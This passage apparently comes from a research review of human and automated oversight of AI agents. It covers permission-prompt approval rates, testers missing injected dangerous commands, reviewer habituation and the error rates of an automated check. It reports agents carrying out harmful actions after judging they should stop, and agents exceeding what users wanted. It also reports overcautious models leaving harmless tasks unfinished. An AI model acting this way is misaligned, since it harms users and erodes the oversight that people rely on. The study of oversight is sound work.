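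General-purpose open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful booking in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. Zhou and colleagues also showed models the pages separately and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning switched on, these models said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks. But when doing the tasks themselves, they carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions, mostly in cases where they had said to stop.

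Asking the model just before the final click whether it should go ahead reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 points with reasoning.

Proprietary models were much safer, causing harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but the caution of some models left tasks unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm on the main tasks. It completed 78% of the harmless versions and stopped without completing 21%. This kind of caution leads an agent with a mentor to ask more questions.

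*AURA-Eval* (2026) similarly found that models acted unsafely less often when they explicitly assessed a risk, but that they sometimes acted unsafely even when they projected the consequences. An agent's ability to describe a danger is therefore weak evidence that it will ask before causing it.

### Whether the person reviews the request

In the theory, the mentor sees the agent's situation and shows the right action. In practice, a person usually sees a proposed command and a button to approve it. The person may not know the state of the system, and approving takes less effort than working out what the agent should do instead.

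Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. How users respond to dangerous commands is a better test.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

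The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But even if people are several times more careful with their own data, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The sample wasn't representative. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference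 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

Reviewers may also become less strict with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, so this doesn't prove that reviewers became less careful. Reviewing code is also a different task from approving a command that is about to run.

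An automated check doesn't get tired, but it is still not the nearly perfect mentor that the theory requires. If it has an independent 89% chance of catching each dangerous command, it has only a 31% chance of catching all ten in a set of ten. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

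Both theorems assume that the mentor follows the same policy throughout, so they don't allow for answers that get worse over time. The testers' answers got worse within 50 prompts, and even the one-dimensional case can require about 32,000 questions in a million steps. Fewer and larger questions might get more attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan covers only the situations that the agent expects, and the theorems depend on the mentor's answers in unexpected situations.
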